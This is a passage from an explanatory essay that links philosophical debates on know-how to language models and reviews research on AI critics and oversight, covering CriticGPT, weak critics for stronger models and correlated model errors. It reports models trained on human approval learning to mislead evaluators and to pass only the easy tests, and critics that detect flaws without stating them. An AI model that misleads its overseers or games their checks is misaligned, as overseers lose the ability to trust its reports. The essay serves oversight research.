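Stanley and Williamson also describe a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident. It would be strange to say that she forgot how to play when she lost her arms, so she too seems to know how to play without being able to.

Anti-intellectualists answer by distinguishing two sorts of ability. Ephraim Glick's *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012) uses such a distinction to defend a qualified version of the view that know-how is ability. A person has a *general* ability to do something if they have what it takes, even when they have no chance to do it, and a *specific* ability if they can do it here and now. In Barker's example, a pastry chef who has run out of butter can't make laminated dough today but still has the general ability to make it.

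On this view, the pianist has kept her general ability and lost only her specific one. Barker points out that if someone miraculously restored her hands, she could play again, which wouldn't be possible if the accident had destroyed the general ability.

Barker then says, similarly, that if Pat knows a way in which he could do the stunts without arthritis, he has the general ability to do them, and the arthritis only stops him from using it. The comparison with the pianist is weaker here, because she played for years and Pat has never done the stunts. If a doctor cured his arthritis and he landed one that afternoon, it would make sense to say that he had the ability all along, but if he needed two more winters of practice first, he had only the potential to acquire it. The word "could" covers both cases, so someone who says that Pat knows how he could do the stunts should say whether they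 mean with or without more practice.

Barker concludes that anyone who knows how to do something is able to do it, because everyone who seems to be a counterexample either lacks the relevant know-how or has the ability after all. This conclusion depends on a broad notion of ability. If a pianist without arms is able to play, then being able to do something doesn't guarantee that a person will ever do it.

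Irina's case raises the opposite question, whether ability is enough for know-how. She believes that the salchow, a skating jump, starts from the front outside edge of the skate, but it starts from the back inside edge. When she tries to do the jump her way, her neurological fault makes her body perform a real salchow, and she doesn't notice the difference. Irina succeeds every time, unlike Sally, who had a single lucky escape in the avalanche. Irina's success still depends on luck, because her fault happens to cancel out her mistake.

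Hardly anyone thinks that Irina knows how to do a salchow. Intellectualists say this is because she doesn't understand the jump. Many anti-intellectualists say that know-how is the ability to do something *intentionally*, and she never does the movements she intends. Both camps therefore agree that reliable success isn't enough for know-how.

Models can also succeed the way Irina does. Suppose a model always solves a certain kind of problem correctly, but anyone who followed the method it describes would get a wrong answer. Its answers are useful, but its description doesn't show how it gets them. The same is true of a judge that rejects flawed proofs but gives the wrong reasons.

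### When only the word is in dispute

Glick uses almost the same ski instructor as Stanley and Williamson, but to support the opposite conclusion. In Glick's version, a student has just watched the instructor do an impressive trick and asks, "Do you know how to do a McTwist?" If the instructor has never learned the McTwist, he should say no, even if he could help someone else learn it.

Wallbridge argues that both sides are right about their own example, because knowing how to do something means knowing a way for *some relevant person* to do it, and who that person is depends on the conversation. Pat counts as knowing how when students are looking for a teacher, since the relevant people are the students, but not when they want to see him do the next trick, since the relevant person is then Pat.

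The same change of context affects the answer in other cases. Suppose a chef has lost his arms and now runs a cookery school. If a student asks whether he knows how to make an omelette, he can say yes. But if someone in his support group for amputees asks the same question during a discussion of how to manage at home, he should say no, unless he has found a way to do it without arms. His knowledge and abilities are the same in both conversations.

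Some languages mark a similar difference with separate words. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a Russian sentence that uses one verb to say that John knows how to play the piano and another to say that he doesn't. Some philosophers conclude that "knows how" has two meanings in English as well. The encyclopedia suggests the sentence may only show the difference between knowing how one could play and knowing how John himself could.

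Much of the argument about Pat is therefore about the word "know". Two people could agree that he can't do the stunts, that he spots every fault, that his students win medals and that he would need two years of practice to land a stunt himself, yet still disagree about whether he "knows how". Observing Pat further wouldn't settle that disagreement. But how much practice he would need and whether his knowledge helps his students more than Albert's would are factual questions.

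### What can stand between a model and the answer

None of these works applies the distinctions to language models. Pat has the knowledge for the stunt but is physically unable to do it. A language model has no body to limit it, but it can fail for several quite different reasons.

**The model may lack the opportunity.** When Claude Opus 5.5 reached the output length limit on some of its sudokus, it was like the chef without butter. The failures show that it lacked the specific ability to solve those puzzles under that limit, but not whether it had the general ability. A confusing prompt or a habit of refusing can also cause failures that leave the general ability unknown. Some philosophers understand ability as what a person would achieve if they tried. The obvious equivalent for a model is what it achieves with a good prompt, enough room to answer, and training that makes it attempt the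 task.

**It succeeds too rarely.** Barker mentions a five-year-old who hits a bull's-eye. In one sense she was able to hit it, because she did, but she can't do it with control, and nobody would say she knows how. A model that solves a puzzle once in a hundred attempts is in a similar position. Unlike the child, the model may be able to gain control by making several hundred attempts and submitting only one that it recognises as right. A model that can do this has the ability to solve the puzzle, as long as it is allowed enough attempts.

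**Finding an answer can require an infeasible search.** As with Lean proofs, anyone who can check answers perfectly could in principle find one by checking every possibility. A computer could do this quickly for the four-by-four sudoku, but a nine-by-nine puzzle with 55 blanks has about 3 × 10⁵² possible grids, too many for any computer to check.

Bengson and Moffett describe a similar case. Louis, a mathematician, knows a procedure for finding any digit of π, but some digits are so far along that no human could reach them. They say he knows how to find such a digit but is unable to. Barker says he is able to, because he can start the calculation, though he will never finish it. By Barker's reasoning, a program that lists grids and checks them would be able to solve any sudoku. Nobody in this dispute expects Louis to produce the digit, so the disagreement is only about words. An overseer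 who needs an answer should ask how long the search would take.

The small model that ranked routes almost perfectly never wrote a correct one. Like Pat, it can judge what it can't do. But Pat also understands how the stunts work and can explain this to others, while nobody has shown that the model understands any way of finding a route. It may only recognise a good route once it's finished, as the novices in the basketball study could see that a ball had missed.

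A model can also resemble Albert. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could nearly always define a concept, but often failed to write an example of it.

The accounts give these verdicts:

| Why the model fails | If know-how is understanding a way to do the task | If know-how requires ability |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks room or a suitable prompt | It knows how if it understands a method | It knows how if it has the general ability |
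| It is right only occasionally | It knows how if it understands a method | It doesn't know how, unless it can pick out its right answers |
| It would need an infeasible search | It knows how but is unable | It knows how and is able, but will never finish (Barker on Louis) |
| It can describe a method but not carry it out | It may know how, though Albert's case is disputed | It knows only how one could do it |
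| It recognises right answers but has no method | It doesn't know how | It doesn't know how |

The accounts agree about the last row, so the route model is not a clear example of knowing how to do something without being able to do it. A model would be a better example if it could also find the error that made an attempt fail, or give hints that helped a weaker solver.

### Would light training settle it?

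If someone gave the pianist new hands and she played a sonata the same day, nobody would think she had learned the piano that morning. A developer could run a similar test on a model that judges answers well but never solves problems, by training it briefly on answers it has judged to be right and seeing whether it starts to solve problems. If very little training is enough, the model probably had most of the skill already.

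The experiment is hard to run because a model that never writes a correct answer has none of its own to select. Even for models that do write some, the gains from self-training stop within a few rounds. The answers would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as a stronger model, but the judge might then learn the skill from those answers, as Pat's students learn it from Pat.

For facts, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding right answers to *other* questions, which is unlikely to have taught their models the missing facts. This works less well for skills, because practice on one sudoku helps with the next.

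Two comparisons would help to separate a skill that the model already had from one that it picked up in training:

- **A poor judge.** As in the test of Ryle's view, the comparison model solves just as badly and also judges badly. If the good judge learns to solve from far fewer examples, its judging probably drew on part of the skill.
- **Random selection.** The developer trains a copy of the good judge on answers picked at random from the same collection. If the copy improves just as much, the judge's verdicts contributed nothing.

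The closest evidence is again the training experiment by Chen and colleagues, but their models could already solve some of the problems, so they were more like competent skiers than like Pat.

If know-how requires ability, a model that begins to succeed at the task after a handful of examples probably knew how all along, while one that needs thousands probably didn't. But an intellectualist can say that either model knew how from the start, provided it understood a method. The experiment can therefore show how close a judge is to being able to do the task, but not whether a judge that is far from able "knows how" to do it.

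A developer choosing a judge can mostly ignore that last question, just as a ski team can hire Pat without settling it. But the difference between knowing how one could do something and being able to do it matters in safety testing. If a developer tests only whether a model can carry out a dangerous procedure by itself, a model like Pat will fail the test and look safe, even though it could coach a capable person through every step.

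## Model critiques that help people find flaws

A model that judges other models' work can help people if it can describe the flaws it notices. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and much of the later work on critics builds on their study.

### Finding flaws in summaries

The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a story about a quiet king called Steve ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", but the summary describes the setting only as a medieval kingdom. A good critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

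Saunders and colleagues trained models on human examples of summarising, judging, critiquing and correcting. They then asked paid workers to list as many flaws as they could in summaries written by the best model, by people doing their best, and by people who had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. Workers who also saw eight critiques by the model listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

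Workers who saw the model's critiques could have listed more flaws simply by accepting whatever it suggested, so the people who had written the misleading summaries checked the workers' lists. Workers who saw critiques found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. The checkers judged 71% of the assisted workers' critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted workers', so the extra critiques were about as likely to be valid as the rest.

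Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions. Workers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the critiques may partly have made up for skimming. Even with critiques, workers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model tells people about all the flaws it can detect. To find out, they compared its generation, verification (which they call discrimination) and critique. They put all three on one scale by measuring how good an answer each produces when the model has two attempts at a question:

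1. **Generation.** Take one of the two answers at random.
2. **Verification.** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw. Keep the one with the lower estimate.
3. **Critique.** The model writes a critique of each answer, and a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. Keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

The score is how often the kept answer beats a random one, with a tie counting as half a win. Generation scores 50% by definition. Always keeping the better answer scores 75%, because half the time the random answer is the same one, which is a tie, and otherwise it is the worse one. If answers are simply right or wrong, the score is

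$$\text{win rate}=\frac{1+a'-a}{2},$$

where $a$ is the model's ordinary accuracy and $a'$ the accuracy of the kept answers. The difference $a'-a$ is the gap that Song and colleagues later measured, so a win rate of 55% means that selection added 10 points.

Besides summaries, the study used tasks where a program could check both answers and critiques. One was 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to "true" or "false" so that every condition on a list holds.

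| Task | What a critique has to state | Which ability picked better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any flaw a person accepts | Verification |
| 3-SAT | A condition that doesn't hold | Verification |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| Reading comprehension | A wrong answer and the right one | Critique |

Using either ability to pick outputs worked better than picking at random, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries and 3-SAT, the models apparently detected flaws that they didn't state. On summaries, the gap between detecting and stating flaws was about the same size in small and large models.

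The other two tasks don't show that models can state flaws they can't detect, because a program checked every critique for the critique score, while the verification score had no such help. When adding numbers, for example, a model could guess that the third digit was wrong. If it wasn't, the program would reject the critique and the answer would count as sound. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this explains the reversal, and that verification would score higher if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they didn't test this.

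Unstated flaws may not explain the whole gap on summaries either. A model might predict that people will criticise a summary because it resembles the work of a writer whose summaries often drew criticism, without noticing anything wrong with it. But this can't explain the gap on 3-SAT, where a program decided which answers were right.

### Why a stated flaw is worth more than a score

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a summary is flawed, but the overseer can't see anything wrong with it. They can trust the model or ignore it, but they have nothing to check. If the model's critique is instead that the story takes place in a video game, they can search the text for "Minecraft". The overseer then only has to judge whether a particular sentence is wrong, which is usually much easier than judging whether there is a flaw anywhere. A model that can detect flaws but not explain them, like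 Ryle's sailor boy who can see a bad knot but not explain it, can help only an overseer who already trusts it.

The difference also matters in training. If a developer rewards answers in which people find no flaws, and the critic can't explain a certain kind of flaw, training won't penalize answers with that flaw and may make them more common. Saunders and colleagues therefore want models to be able to explain every flaw they can detect, though they admit that some flaws may be impossible to put into words.

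By naming a flaw, a model can even correct the people who decide which answers count as right. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models review short programs from public test collections. Of the programs that at least one model rejected, 135 were listed as correct in the collections and had also passed a first audit. Other checks had already shown 38 of these to be defective, and Farrag found defects in another 39. In 29 of those 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had named the defect, and without that explanation the rejection would have looked like another false alarm.

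### CriticGPT and planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

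People who compare critiques may not know about a bug that every critique missed, so the team paid contractors to plant bugs. One program was supposed to return n separate empty lists. A contractor changed the code to `[[]] * n`, which returns the same list n times, so anything added to one list appears in all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a review, checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

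The team compared the critics with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used. The contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They are sure that some people could have beaten the models.

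The critics also reported many more trivial or non-existent problems than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. To control this trade-off, the team had CriticGPT write many critiques of each program, then chose the one with the highest score. Each critique's score was its reward-model score plus a bonus for every passage it commented on. A larger bonus favours longer critiques.

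Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. They therefore contributed mainly by checking its critiques, which is easier when a critique states the flaw.

In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and the critique may have swayed the reviewers. But CriticGPT found hundreds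 of errors that the first reviewers had missed.

### When most flags are false alarms

The same result means that about three quarters of CriticGPT's objections did not reveal a serious problem. This is normal when flaws are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and that a critic flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 flawed outputs and 95 sound ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or 30%, are right. In general, if a share $p$ of outputs is flawed, and the critic flags a share $t$ of the flawed ones and $f$ of the sound ones, then

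$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

| Critic | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Catches 100%, with 10% false alarms | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Catches 80%, with 1% false alarms | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |

Catching every flaw barely raises the share of flags that mark real flaws, while cutting false alarms to 1% nearly triples it. The first critic is still useful, because an overseer who examines only its 135 flags, less than a seventh of the outputs, can find 40 of the 50 flaws. The other ten are among the 865 outputs that the critic passed, which nobody will check again.

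The reviewer models in Farrag's study did much better than the critic in this example. When they had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they caught 99% of the buggy programs and wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, 35% of their rejections would be false alarms if one program in ten were buggy, and 53% if one in twenty were, as in the example. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because Farrag searched for hidden defects mainly in programs the models had rejected.

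Asking only for a verdict lowered the rate of wrong rejections to 3.7%, but left developers without an explanation to check. Farrag used other models to judge the explanations for correct rejections, and they marked 99.5% as identifying the actual bug. The proposed fixes passed the programs' tests 93.1% of the time.

False alarms can overwhelm the people who have to check them. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, paid outsiders who reported security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), it ended the scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as real flaws below 5%. Adding more critics doesn't necessarily help. In the same study, more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to refute the claim, all endorsed a supposed vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that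 it did not exist.

### Training can make errors harder to see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model to win people's approval can make its mistakes harder for them to catch. An overseer who is tired of a critic's false alarms might prefer to judge without one, but would then risk missing these mistakes.

The researchers used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs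 with two or three simple tests.

People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
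| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training. With the first reward, people's verdicts were wrong 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes for the questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The question-answering model had made up evidence before training too, but afterward its evidence was more convincing, and it no longer began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8%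 of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to recognize as wrong, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

The reward favoured whatever people were likely to approve, including errors they were likely to miss, so models could learn to mislead people without intending to. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

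The evaluators had little time and the models were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to careful experts and current models. Still, the experiment shows that people's accuracy as judges can change, so a developer who measures it before training a model on human approval can't assume it will be the same afterward.

Training critics on human preferences creates the same problem, since people may also approve of a persuasive but false objection. The planted bugs somewhat reduced this problem for CriticGPT because the people ranking its critiques already knew about one real bug in the code.

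### Critics in use in 2025 and 2026

Code review has become the main practical use of critics. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI now runs on every code change its staff propose. CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code, but this reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. Its developers accept that it will miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They value a comment at

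$$qS-V-(1-q)F,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ is what catching a real bug saves, $V$ is the cost of checking the comment and $F$ is the extra cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right, so even the critic whose flags were right 30% of the time would be worth using. But a comment about a typo that saves two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes five.

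Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 46%. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. In a separate test on known bugs, limiting the reviewer's computation also reduced its performance more on Codex's code than on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues see no sign so far that oversight is weakening meaningfully, but they warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

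Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the findings and rank them by severity. A person still has to approve every change. Since Anthropic introduced the system, the share of proposed changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect, although some may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

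*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 1,000 past code changes, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change was accepted, and the rest were found afterwards. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs caught before acceptance and 64.2% of those found afterwards in its top five comments. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. The test doesn't count false alarms.

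Adding the bugs that people caught to those that Claude Opus 5 caught gives 82.1%. But this assumes that people would still find the same bugs after reading the model's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who were given AI reviews focused on the places the AI had commented on. The developers found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

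How a critic presents its findings may affect how well people use them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied people checking facts in answers from Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. When they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. As people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping. This suggests that a critic should quote the faulty line or give the input that makes a program fail, so that people can judge the problem for themselves.

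Reviewing a finished change is harder when an agent has spent hours on it, so some researchers have critics comment while the agent is still working. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), an open model solved 8.8% of a set of software tasks alone and 26.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its critic, while the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28. The critic was a much stronger model, so some of the improvement may have come from its own ability to solve the tasks. *Opera* (2026) describes a critic that supports each objection with evidence and tracks each problem until the agent has fixed it, with a second check to screen the critic's feedback. This method helped most of the agents tested, including some that acted as their own critics.

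These critics advise the agent, but an overseer also needs to know what the agent did. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) cites evidence that most code changes proposed by agents receive no review, and that other agents often review the rest. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a way to direct people to the few decisions in a long task that most need checking. Its test cases include requirements an agent left out and substitutions that changed what a program does.

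## Weaker critics for stronger models

Many critics now in use are at least as capable as the models they review. Overseers of the most capable model can't rely on such a critic, because every other model is weaker. A weaker critic has to assess work that it could not have done.

The relevant tasks are those that a strong model sometimes solves and a weak model hardly ever does. The weak model sees the strong model's answers but no answer key. It is useful as a verifier if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and as a critic if the strong model, after reading its critiques, corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Neither job obviously requires the weak model to be able to solve the task.

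### Asking for less than an answer

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak model can give a critique more easily than a label or a score. A supervisor has to solve a problem to label it and judge a whole answer to score it, but it can critique an answer by pointing out one thing to check. For example, someone who can't add up 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + … + 1/(99×100) can still tell the strong model to check the last term. Such a critique contains no wrong answer for the strong model to copy. The main danger is that it may lead the model to change an answer that was already right.

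Some evidence suggests that spotting an error takes less skill than recovering from it. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model took over partway through a smaller model's wrong solutions. On problems it could usually solve from scratch, its success rate fell from 82% to 29% as it took over later, and it often ended with the smaller model's wrong answer. But when the researchers asked it to list the errors, 73 to 81% of the ones it listed were real, regardless of how badly it did at continuing the solutions. These percentages don't measure how many errors it missed.

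Jin and colleagues first tested weak critics without training. The strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. They used GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), IFEval (following precise instructions) and 60 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16.

| Strong model and weak critic | Test | 1 attempt, alone | 1 attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critiques |
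|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Phi-4, Phi-4-mini | IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B | AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The weak Qwen3 model solved only 40% of the AIME problems in one attempt, yet the strong model solved two more of the 60 problems with the weak model's critiques than without them. This comparison favours the critiques, because the strong model writes twice for each revised answer. It is fairer to compare eight revised answers with sixteen unrevised ones. On that basis, critiques still helped on GPQA Diamond (86.4% with critiques against 83.8% without) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%), but not on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

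To test the effect of bad critiques, Jin and colleagues took critiques that had led Phi-4 to replace a right answer with a wrong one and reused each for all of Phi-4's answers to the same question. With four attempts at GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell to 68.2%, from 74.8% without critiques. Reusing critiques that had corrected a wrong answer raised it to 80.3%. Picking out the helpful critiques this way requires knowing the right answers.

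### Training on the critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to do without the critic. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model writes a critique of each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in view.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.
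5. The strong model learns to predict, without seeing the critique, what it would have predicted with the critique in view.

In the last step, one model is both teacher and student. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the original answer and $f$ for the critique. At each token $t$ of the original answer, training reduces the difference between two probability distributions over the next token:

$$\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big).$$

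KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The left-hand distribution is the student's and the right-hand one is the teacher's, which stays fixed during the update. If the critique lowers the probability that the teacher assigns to a careless step, training lowers the student's probability for that step too. The next round starts from new answers, so the critiques address the model's current mistakes.

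On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The science experiment used Qwen3 base models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and had 129 training questions and 121 test questions. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best round but fell to 39.3% in the last. Jin and colleagues chose the best round using the test questions, so the true gain in science may be close to one percentage point.

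The filter is a more serious problem for oversight because it requires knowing which revised answers are correct, and weak critics are meant for situations where nobody knows. The experiment shows that a strong model can learn from a weak critic after an answer key has removed most of the critic's bad advice, but it leaves open whether the unfiltered advice would be good enough.

### Advice or a second look?

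A strong model might improve its answer simply because it gets a second look. Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, but their IFEval results suggest that the second look matters a lot. With 16 attempts, even critiques chosen for having spoiled an answer gave 88.0%, compared with 77.8% for no revision and 90.8% for the normal critiques. Some instructions may have had no harmful critique to reuse, which would inflate the 88.0%. The results are also noisy. With one attempt there is only one critique to choose from, so the helpful and harmful versions should score the same, but they scored 73.8% and 68.3%.

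Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran the missing comparison on writing tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model revised the same first drafts, which averaged 72.33 points, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
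| The trained critic's critique of this draft | 2.78 |
| A critique of this draft by an untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |

About a third of the trained critic's gain came simply from revising, and the rest depended on a critique that fitted the draft. For the much larger untrained critic, revising without feedback would have given about two thirds of the gain. Kim and colleagues trained their critic specifically to help the writer, and it was as large as the writer, so a weak critic may well contribute less.

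They also found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions based on them were hardly better. Larger revisers made much better use of the same critiques. This is encouraging for using weak critics, since the strong model does the revising.

Specific advice helps more on some tasks than on others. In *CriticGEC* (2026), full critiques from a trained critic raised a model's score on correcting Chinese grammar from 19.0 to 46.4. When the feedback was only "Incorrect; please try again", the model found slightly more errors but also changed much that was already correct. An untrained critic lowered the score. In the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, replacing specific feedback with generic feedback reduced a gain of about 4.6 points by only 1.5. But that model received feedback only on answers known to be wrong, so even generic feedback gave it the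 useful information that its answer was wrong.

To find out what a weak critic's knowledge contributes, a developer could give the strong model the same first answers and have it revise them under four conditions:

- with no critique
- with a critique the weak model wrote for an unrelated question
- with the weak model's critique of this answer
- with the strong model's own critique of this answer

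The difference between the third condition and the better of the first two measures the value of the weak critic's advice. If the fourth condition does as well as the third, the developer doesn't need the weak critic. The comparison should include answers that start out right, because otherwise every change looks like an improvement.

### Checking by surprise

A second model can also be useful without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how surprised another was by the answer. When Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, which is a sign that the answer may be wrong. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the measure is

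$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the second model gives to each token. A score of 1 means no surprise, and a score of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as surprising as a guess among four equally likely options.

Gorbett and Jana tested the measure by how often it gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one, which would be 50% for a useless measure. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the average was 73%, compared with 59% for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The second model apparently didn't have to be more capable than the first on MMLU, since the correlation between the capability gap and the quality of the check was only +0.12. Models of the same size from different families gave some of the best results. On TriviaQA, where a model has to supply the answer itself, the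 correlation was +0.63, so stronger checkers tended to do better.

A multiple-choice question has few possible answers, but two models that make unrelated mistakes still rarely choose the same wrong one. Suppose each of two models is right on 70% of four-option questions and spreads its mistakes evenly. When the first model is right, the second agrees 70% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second picks the same wrong option only 10% of the time. Treating disagreement as a sign of error therefore gives a balanced accuracy of (70 + 90)/2 = 80%, although neither model is more capable. On an open question, such as who founded a certain company, a checker that lacks the fact will assign low probability to the right name as well as to wrong ones. The checker needs information the first model lacks, and a model of similar strength often has the same gaps.

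The same arithmetic suggests that even a weaker model could help with multiple-choice questions. A checker that is right only 40% of the time would agree with 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60%. But Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker weaker than the model it checked. Models of the same size aren't always equally capable either. In one of the study's best pairs, both models had 7 billion parameters, but the checker scored 72% on MMLU and the other model 56%. With at most 15 pairs, the study could also have missed a moderate correlation.

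### When the critic makes the same mistakes

The 80% figure depends on the two models making unrelated mistakes. If they always made the same ones, they would never disagree and the check would catch nothing. Two accurate models agree most of the time anyway, so the question is how much more they agree than chance would predict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with

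$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them (64% where both are right and 1.3% where both make the same mistake). If they actually agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

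Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

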